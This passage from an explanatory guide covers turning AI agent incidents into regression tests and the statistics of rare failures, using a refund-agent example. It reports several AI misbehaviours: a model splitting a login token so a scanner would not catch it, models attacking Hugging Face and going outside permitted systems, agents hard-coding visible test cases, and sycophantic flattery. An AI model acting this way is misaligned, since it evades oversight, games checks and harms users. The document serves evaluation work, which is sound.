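The shop now writes variants that break the rule in different ways. As with the kettle task, these variants need counterparts with the opposite answer, so the shop adds matching cases in which the agent should pay.

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Customer says a manager approved $240 by phone | Pay nothing, ask a manager |
| Customer pastes an email that seems to come from a manager | Pay nothing, ask a manager |
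| Customer asks for three refunds of $80 on the same order | Pay nothing, ask a manager |
| The table has an approval for $240, but on another order | Pay nothing, ask a manager |
| The table has an approval for $240 on this order | Pay $240 |
| Customer mentions a manager but is owed only $64 | Pay $64 |

The test includes three refunds of $80 because each is within the limit and only the total is too large. In a similar case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

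*V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* recommends finding variants systematically with a coverage map, a technique from the testing of computer chips and self-driving cars. The tester lists the features that could matter and the values each can take, then generates random scenarios for every combination. The shop's map might have four sources of approval (the customer's word, an email, a note on the order and the approvals table), three sizes of refund, and two points in the conversation where the subject comes up. That makes 24 combinations, including the original incident. The team can then see which combinations it has never tried, even though it can't list every possible conversation.

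### Checking that the test can fail

Before relying on the test, the shop should check that the old version fails it and a correct reference solution passes. If the old version passes every time, the test has missed the fault or needs more trials. Here, the old version overpays in 6 of 20 trials and the repaired version in none. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

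If no old version of a model fails a regression test, developers can check the test on a deliberately bad version. Anthropic rebuilt a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but the test might just have been too hard. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test could detect at least that kind of model.

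### Trials and threshold

The number of trials depends on how low a failure rate the shop wants to detect. Ten trials would show the fault at least once 97% of the time if it returned at its old rate of 30%, but only 40% of the time if it returned at 5%. At 5%, it would take 60 trials to see the fault 95% of the time. The shop can get 60 trials by running 12 variants five times each, which also covers more situations.

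One overpayment in those 60 trials blocks the release, with no retries. This strict threshold is practical because code can compare the amount paid with the approvals table almost without error, and a sound agent should never overpay. Wrongful refusals do less harm, so the shop allows up to three in 60 trials of the matching cases. An agent that wrongly refuses 2% of such customers would pass 97% of the time, while one that refuses 15% would almost always fail. In Anthropic's course example every test must pass, though the company says a suite of 20 to 50 tests may set a lower threshold.

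The best repair may be to change the payment tool rather than the model. The shop can program the tool to reject any refund that would take an order's total refunds above $100 unless the approvals table allows it. The tests are still useful because a later change to the tool could remove the limit, and because the agent must not tell a customer that it has paid $240 when the tool has refused.

### Owners and retirement

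Anthropic's course recommends that the team that owned an incident write the test for it, and that the test stay in the suite. It also suggests measuring how long an incident takes to become a test, and comparing the regressions that tests catch with those that reach users. According to the guide, Anthropic found it most effective in its own work to have a dedicated team own the testing software while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. At the shop, the refunds team would own the Dana test and, when it fails, decide whether the agent, the grader or the policy is wrong.

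The shop should not retire a test just because it has passed for a year, since the failure could return, but it would save money by running the test weekly instead of on every change. The test should change when the rule changes. If the shop raises the limit to $300, the agent should pay the $240 without approval, and the old test would fail an agent that behaves correctly. The owner should then raise the amount in the test to, say, $400. The shop can delete the test if the agent can no longer issue refunds, or if another test checks the same thing.

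### What OpenAI and Anthropic did after their incidents

Both companies say they turned incidents from 2026 into tests. After its model got round restrictions during internal use, OpenAI paused access and developed what it calls "incident-derived evaluations" from the failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is the most direct evidence that the method works. But OpenAI gives no figures. It also changed the model's training, added a monitor that can pause a session, and gave users more control, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement.

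Anthropic built three scenarios from its own incidents and those of other organisations, and made them a standard part of testing before release. In a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published more detail than OpenAI, including its doubts about whether the results apply to real situations.

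Turning a failure into a test makes a system safer only if the test captures the cause of the failure, the repair fixes the whole class of similar failures without breaking anything else, and future failures resemble past ones.

### Whether the test captures the cause

A test can reproduce an incident's outward features without reproducing its cause. In Anthropic's hacking scenario, models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that some part of the situation was fake. That claim was false in the real incidents but is true in the test, so a model that acts badly in the test may be reasoning badly or may have noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

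The refund shop is in a better position because its experiment with the deleted sentence identified the trigger, and the rule is easy to check. When the cause of an incident is unknown, a test is still worth having, but passing it is weaker evidence that the problem is gone.

### Whether the repair reaches the whole class

Programmers often fix the case they are working on and miss related ones, and so do AI agents. A conference presentation of *SWE-ABS* describes 100 of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. In 29 of them, the agent had fixed the main case but missed related places in the program.

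*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) measured how far success on visible cases carries over to hidden ones. The researchers asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. Of the 25 tasks, ten were to build an agent from a written description, ten were to add features to an existing agent, and five were to raise an existing agent's benchmark score. In the building and feature tasks, the coding agent could test its work on two visible cases while working. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements that were in the description but not in the visible cases.

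| Work | Visible cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| 11 creation runs that scored at least 90 out of 100 on visible cases | 90 or more | 9.9 on average |
| One editing run | 100 | 28.3 |
| Benchmark improvement, average gain | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

One of the 11 creation runs produced a program with its two visible cases hard-coded. On PinchBench, a benchmark, two coding agents built agents that looked for keywords and followed a prepared script for each type of visible task. Scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible tasks but fell by about 15 points on the hidden tasks in both cases. Feedback about a fault often didn't help either. In eight of ten editing runs by one model, the finished agent still broke a requirement named in the feedback when it was tested on hidden cases.

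The creation figures overstate the effect of fitting to examples, because the hidden cases tested additional requirements and many of the new agents crashed or ran out of time. The benchmark results isolate that effect better, because the visible and hidden tasks came from the same pool. But part of the benchmark gap is still due to luck, because the procedure kept the version that scored highest on the visible tasks.

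Visible examples are still valuable. In a follow-up on two creation tasks, Wang and colleagues found that going from no visible examples to two raised the hidden score by 34 points on one task and 29 on the other. Going from two to four didn't change the score on the first task and lowered it on the second, though with only three runs per condition, the fall may be chance. Similarly, engineers probably learn what the rule means from the first few cases in a known-failure set, and after that they can improve the score without improving the agent.

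Changes to training sometimes reduce failures they weren't meant to fix. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its newest models, even though it had not been tracking the problem closely when it trained them. It attributes the drop to other improvements in training.

### Fitting to the tests and held-out variants

A set of known failures becomes less useful as developers tune the system to pass it. Suppose an engineer adds this line to the refund agent's instructions: "If a customer says that Dana approved a refund, refuse." The Dana test now passes, but the agent may still approve the refund when a customer names a different manager. This can happen without dishonesty. If a team tries 30 versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the best score, some of the improvement will be specific to those tests.

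The tests can also enter the model's training data, as those of SWE-bench Verified did. The shop might publish them, or a provider might train on logs that contain them, and a later model could then give the right answers without having learned the rule. A developer can also deliberately train a model on its past failures and then report its score on those same failures.

The remedy is to hide some variants from the engineers. Suppose the shop's known-failure set has grown to 200 tasks. Engineers can use 100 of them freely. A colleague outside the team keeps the other 100, runs them only before a release, and reports the score but not the transcripts. If the agent passes 98 of the visible tasks and 84 of the hidden ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and 84% is the better estimate of how well the repairs work on similar cases.

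The hidden variants have to differ in substance. Changing Dana to David would catch only the crudest overfitting, but replacing the phone call with a forged email tests whether the agent has learned the rule. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* recommends that developers who train their own models generate new random scenarios within each combination on the coverage map, so that they don't test a repair on the data used to make it.

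Hidden tests also become less useful as the team uses them. Once an engineer reads a hidden transcript to find a fault, that task belongs in the visible set and needs a replacement. Even the score alone reveals something about the hidden tests if the team sees it after every small change.

### Whether the repair breaks something else

A repair that stops overpayments may cause wrongful refusals. Suppose 20 customers a month falsely claim a manager's approval, and the old agent pays six of them. A new line in the instructions stops all six payments, but it also makes the agent refuse 5% of the 2,000 customers with valid claims, which is 100 wrongful refusals. The Dana test would pass, and only the matching cases would show the wrongful refusals.

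Fear of side effects can also lead a developer to reject a good fix. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at legitimate obstacles. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. It no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness, and believes that leaving them out probably made the model more likely to misbehave. To avoid both errors, a developer has to measure the benefit and the side effect with enough trials to see each clearly.

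### Whether future failures resemble past ones

Regression testing exists because old faults return. But when Anthropic said that its testing now covered its incidents, it added that the testing "did not anticipate them" and that other gaps probably remained. The incidents only partly resembled earlier failures. Anthropic had seen milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

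A developer can estimate how many coming failures will be of a new kind with a method that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Sort the logged failures into kinds and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of an unseen kind is:

number of kinds seen once / total number of failures

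Suppose the shop has logged 200 failures, and 60 kinds of failure appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be a new kind is 60/200, or 30%. To see why, we can treat each logged failure in turn as the next one to arrive and check whether the other 199 include its kind. They don't for the 60 failures whose kind appears only once.

Therefore, even if the shop permanently fixed every kind of failure in its log and caused no new ones, about 30% of its failures would continue, and its tests would cover none of them. This estimate is uncertain. If 20 other kinds appear exactly twice in the log, for example, the 95% interval is roughly 21% to 39%.

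The estimate also assumes that the log is a random sample and that the mix of failures stays the same. A log built from complaints breaks the first assumption, and a new model or product line breaks the second. The result also depends on how finely the shop sorts its failures. If it counts failures on different products as different kinds, nearly every failure is new. A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if one repair would fix both. The method also ignores how serious each failure is, so the 30% might be anything from spelling mistakes to emptied accounts.

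### Seeking failures in advance

If many failures are still unseen, waiting for customers to find them may be a poor strategy. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues that developers should map the conditions a system must handle and fix failures across whole areas of that map, instead of patching one incident at a time.

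Their main example is a 2023 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck. They infer that Tesla patched this scenario, because they know of no later fire truck crashes, and they say the same system failed in 2025 beside a parked school bus. They argue that a repair covering all public service vehicles stopped in traffic would have prevented the second failure. The example is weaker than it looks because, judging by the headlines they cite, the first car was using Autopilot and the second was using FSD, a different Tesla product, and the second car hit child-sized dummies.

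They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose there are *M* situations in which a system fails, and they fall into *K* equal groups with a common cause. One situation, chosen at random, comes up in each round. A reactive developer tries to repair that situation alone and succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of rounds until everything works is:

(*M*/*p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*)

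A proactive developer tries to repair the whole group, so *K* replaces *M*, and *p* is smaller because the repair is harder. With 200 situations in 20 groups, a 50% success rate for single repairs and 10% for group repairs, the reactive developer needs about 2,350 rounds and the proactive one about 720. The reactive developer completes the first repair after two rounds on average, but needs 400 for the last, because the one remaining situation rarely comes up. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who needs one last coupon to complete a set. In this example, group repairs are faster if they succeed more than about 3% of the time.

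However, the proactive developer in this calculation also waits for a failure before repairing the group it belongs to. The calculation therefore supports drawing broad lessons from incidents, as the shop does with its variants, more than searching for failures before they happen. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears if failures have little in common or if group repairs are far harder than single ones. They also accept that a quick patch is often right in an emergency.

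The best argument for collecting failures from use is that some failures in a real shop happen daily and others once a year, whereas the calculation treats every situation as equally common. Customers therefore reveal the most frequent failures first, and fixing those helps the most people. Customers also do things that no designer would anticipate. OpenAI and Anthropic both have specialists who look for failures in advance, but both learned of these problems only after their models had acted.

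Collecting failures from use is a bad plan for those the shop can't tolerate even once, such as an agent paying every refund twice overnight. To find these, the shop should use its map and hire people to try to trick the agent. For ordinary failures, the Good–Turing estimate can help divide effort between searching for new kinds and repairing known ones. At 30%, a lot of searching is worthwhile. If the log grows to 2,000 failures with only 40 kinds seen once, the estimate falls to 2%, and the shop would gain more by repairing the kinds it already knows.

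## What a clean result says about rare and severe failures

The shop draws 500 conversations at random from the kinds its customers start and runs the refund agent once on each. The agent passes them all, but an agent that fails occasionally could produce the same result.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time gets through 500 trials without a failure 61% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, that happens less than 1% of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

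(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), emergency medicine researchers recommend the rule of three when an event has not yet occurred in their data, and reliability engineers face the same problem with parts that have never failed.

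| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The figure of 6,000 failures a day is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. A higher number is implausible because an agent with a failure rate above 0.6% would fail at least once in more than 95% of 500-trial tests. If one of the 500 trials had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.9%.

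The rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 90% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.9 × 500), or 0.67%, and if it detects none, a clean result is no evidence of a low failure rate. The rule also assumes that the trials represent real conversations. The shop chose many of the tasks in its regression suite because the agent already passed them, so the rule does not apply to that suite, however many trials it contains.

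### Why reruns are not new evidence

The shop could also reach 500 clean trials by running 20 tasks 25 times each. Suppose the agent always fails on 5% of the kinds of request that customers make. Twenty tasks chosen at random will miss all of those kinds 36% of the time, and running each task 2,500 times instead of 25 would not change that. For failures that depend entirely on the request, the shop has 20 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 14%. All 500 trials count as independent observations only if the agent fails at random and equally often on every kind of request.

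Most agents fall somewhere in between. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adjusts for this with the design effect, a formula from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group of related trials, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With 25 runs of each task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 500 trials provide about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. The shop can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, which has no failures to compare, so it would have to use earlier tests.

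The same confusion can make a published figure hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (about 1.2%) produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per response, which is what users experience, is unknown.

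Rerunning a request can show whether it fails occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A single run of each request would have missed nearly all of these failures.

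### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives a limit but doesn't tell the risk manager how far to revise her opinion of the agent. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, approaches this by comparing two hypotheses: that the failure rate is *p*, which would be too high, and that it is an acceptable *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

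likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the higher rate.

Kaur's main example compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model with the higher rate passes all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and a model with the lower rate does so 77.1% of the time. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should, after a clean result, lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

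The same 520 clean prompts are much better evidence about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to 7%.

Kaur's two theorems find the boundary between these situations. Let *τ* be the likelihood ratio that the evaluator wants to reach, such as 0.1 to cut the odds tenfold. The number of clean trials required is approximately:

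*n* = −ln *τ* / [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

If *N* is the largest number of trials anyone can afford, solving for *p* gives the boundary:

*p*(min) = −ln *τ* / [*N* × (1 − *r*)]

- **Theorem 1:** for any failure rate above *p*(min), there is an affordable number of trials at which a clean result reaches the target.
- **Theorem 2:** for any failure rate below *p*(min), no affordable number of clean trials reaches it, however varied the prompts are.

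With a limit of 100,000 trials, *r* = 0.5 and a modest target of halving the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 trials. Kaur gives the number of clean trials needed to distinguish several failure rates from rates half as high:

| Higher failure rate | To halve its odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
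| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The strength of evidence needed for release depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the evaluator should require test results that cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100.

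The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Suites of that size can give strong evidence about failures that occur once in a hundred trials, but almost none about failures that occur once in ten thousand. A model that fails 0.01% of the time would pass the largest suite without a failure 81% of the time. Kaur draws both conclusions, and disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless and with developers who cite clean results as proof of safety.

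Distinguishing a failure rate from one half as high is hard because the failure is rare. Even if the alternative were a perfect agent, with *r* = 0, the formula would only halve the number of trials.

### A clean sheet against one failure

Kaur also asks whether a clean result or a single failure is stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in *n* trials is:

(1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ⁻¹

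The table applies both formulas to 520 trials.

| Failure rates compared | Clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by | One failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher failure rate is about ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], where *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one. For 520 trials and *r* = 1/2, this is 0.13%. The clean result is stronger evidence only above this rate. At 0.01%, it barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. The threshold is proportional to 1/*n*, so clean results from a larger suite are informative about rarer failures.

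Kaur claims that a clean sheet can outweigh a failure, but in the first two rows of the table, the single failure also lowers the odds of the higher rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure suggests that the true rate is lower. The clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

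A single reproducible failure also proves that the system can fail in that way, while no number of clean trials can rule that failure out. One confirmed double refund proves that the agent can pay twice, even if its likelihood ratio for a particular pair of rates is close to 1.

### What Kaur's result assumes

The theorems assume roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts near misses can move the boundary because it measures a more frequent event. If the shop counts every conversation in which the agent starts to prepare an unauthorised refund, it may learn something from 500 trials even though completed unauthorised refunds are too rare to appear.

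Kaur's examples use assumed failure rates, not measured ones. For the bound to apply, the trials must also resemble real use, since a clean result on test prompts does not limit the failure rate on different prompts. The system must behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

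### Older limits on testing for very high reliability

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

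In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, which they represent by treating all rates as equally plausible, the probability that the program runs for a further time *t* without failing is:

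*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If nothing was known about a program before it ran without failure, it has an even chance of running that long again without one. The same reasoning applies to conversations. An operator that knew nothing about its agent before 500 clean trials should give it about an even chance of handling the next 500 conversations without a failure. At a million conversations a day, those 500 would take 43 seconds.

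Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked backwards from a desired conclusion. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and someone wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million. That person must have believed before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

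Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and later fixes improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take 1.3 years instead of a million. The refund agent is closer to these systems than to an aircraft, since the shop can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. But at $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for complex agents, three million trials would cost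 $15 million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument. They wrote that cheap simulation had made much longer tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test software and the judgment of each result could be trusted. Others had supposed that they set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, which they denied. What testing can show depends on the system and on what else is known about it.

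### Evidence from outside the test

If clean trials can't provide enough confidence, the rest has to come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's record, mathematical proofs and backup systems, and concluded that each helps but usually not enough. For example, if a team's last eight products all met their reliability targets and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the ninth will is only (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

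They were more hopeful about designs that rely less on complicated software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry advised against assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate protection as well. A refund limit in the shop's payment tool follows the same principle.

### Searching where failures are likely

Random sampling wastes most trials on conversations that go well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests new models by having them write the next reply in real past conversations. The paper notes that a test on even a million such conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

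A directed search can provide more evidence per trial. In Kaur's framework, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the search succeeds against an unsafe system than against an acceptable one. If a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. But if the team would break 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds by only a third.

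These percentages are illustrative. To measure the first one, the shop needs a system it knows is unsafe, such as the version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to exploit flaws. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because the testers choose each message based on the last reply.

Testers can also divide a severe failure into steps and test each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by getting through several stages in order. In their example, the agent fails all ten trials at each of four stages. From these results, testers can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%, as long as it makes only a limited number of attempts in use, where an attempt is one try at one stage. The limit they calculate is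 at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation assumes that each stage is no easier in use than in the test, which testers can't check from the test itself.

Importance sampling measures rare failures by making them common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a certain bad answer half the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each bad answer then counts as 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 samples, about 250 bad answers add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 0.01%. Without the alteration, 500 samples would probably have contained no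 bad answers.

In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model would have to ask the provider to run it. Harmless-looking changes in wording can also greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated harmful answer rate of about one in eight million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for a paraphrase.

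Another approach reaches rare failures in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, the responses left after three stages are among the most extreme one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals, the group estimated how often models write extremely long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings of words derived from another model's vocabulary, and the group warns that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

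### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict failures in a much larger deployment. The method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query once. Two queries may both pass a single trial even though one fails once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion, and this difference shows how close the model is to failing on each.

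They measure this probability, *q*, for each query in the test and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *q*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study record floods and similar events, suggests that these points should often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

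Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *q* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The values of −ln *q* at these thresholds are 9.2 and 6.9, so making the query ten times rarer multiplies −ln *q* by 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, or probabilities of 0.56% for one query in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about one time in 50, although no query in a test of 1,000 came near that rate.

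Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

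Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they were tested only on deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. For a test of 500 trials, that limit is 500,000 conversations, which a system handling a million a day passes on its first day.

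Angell and colleagues later tested a related prediction. They estimated the rate of harmful answers for 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, and used 30% of the paraphrases to predict how bad the worst of the others would be. The predictions were accurate, but they came directly from the observed distribution, without extending a line beyond it, so they don't show that Jones and colleagues' extrapolation works. The random split could also put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which would make the unseen queries less new than a real customer's. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to obtain more accurate elicitation probabilities, which would improve the forecast's inputs but also leave the extrapolation untested.

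### When some failures cost far more than others

A pass rate counts every failure equally. Suppose the refund agent has two faults. In 0.5% of conversations it refunds an item that the policy doesn't cover, which costs the shop $40 on average. In 0.01% it gets stuck in a loop and pays the same $100 refund 200 times, which costs $20,000. The expected loss per conversation is the failure rate multiplied by the cost:

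| Fault | Rate | Cost of one failure | Expected loss per conversation | Chance of appearing in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund outside the policy | 0.5% | $40 | $0.20 | 92% |
| Repeated refund | 0.01% | $20,000 | $2.00 | 5% |

The repeated refund costs ten times as much overall as the refunds outside the policy, but the test will probably miss it. Fixing every refund outside the policy would raise the pass rate from 99.49% to 99.99% but reduce the shop's losses by only about 9%. Fixing the repeated refund would raise the pass rate by only 0.01 points but reduce losses by about 91%.

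The rule of three also gives an upper bound on expected loss. If a fault costs *C* each time it occurs, the bound after *n* clean trials is 3*C*/*n* per conversation. For the $20,000 fault, 500 clean trials give a bound of $120. The shop would need 300,000 clean trials to lower that to $0.20, but only 600 to reach the same bound for the $40 fault.

The shop should therefore report failures separately by severity, as the Princeton group does with safety violations, and put an approximate cost next to each rate. For the most expensive failures, reducing the cost may be easier than proving that the rate is low. If the payment tool limits each order to $100, the loop can cost at most $100. At the same failure rate, the expected loss falls from $2 per conversation to one cent.

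## Whether the tests cover what users do

The shop's 500 clean conversations put an upper limit on the failure rate only for similar conversations. A test suite may have no tasks for a certain behaviour, which can then get worse without affecting the score. It may also test everything that matters but in the wrong proportions, with 50 tasks on a request that hardly anyone makes and five on the most common one. Developers can correct the proportions by reweighting the results, but this doesn't help with behaviours that nobody tested.

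### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it was too quick to agree with users and flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

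Before the release, OpenAI carried out four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
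| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

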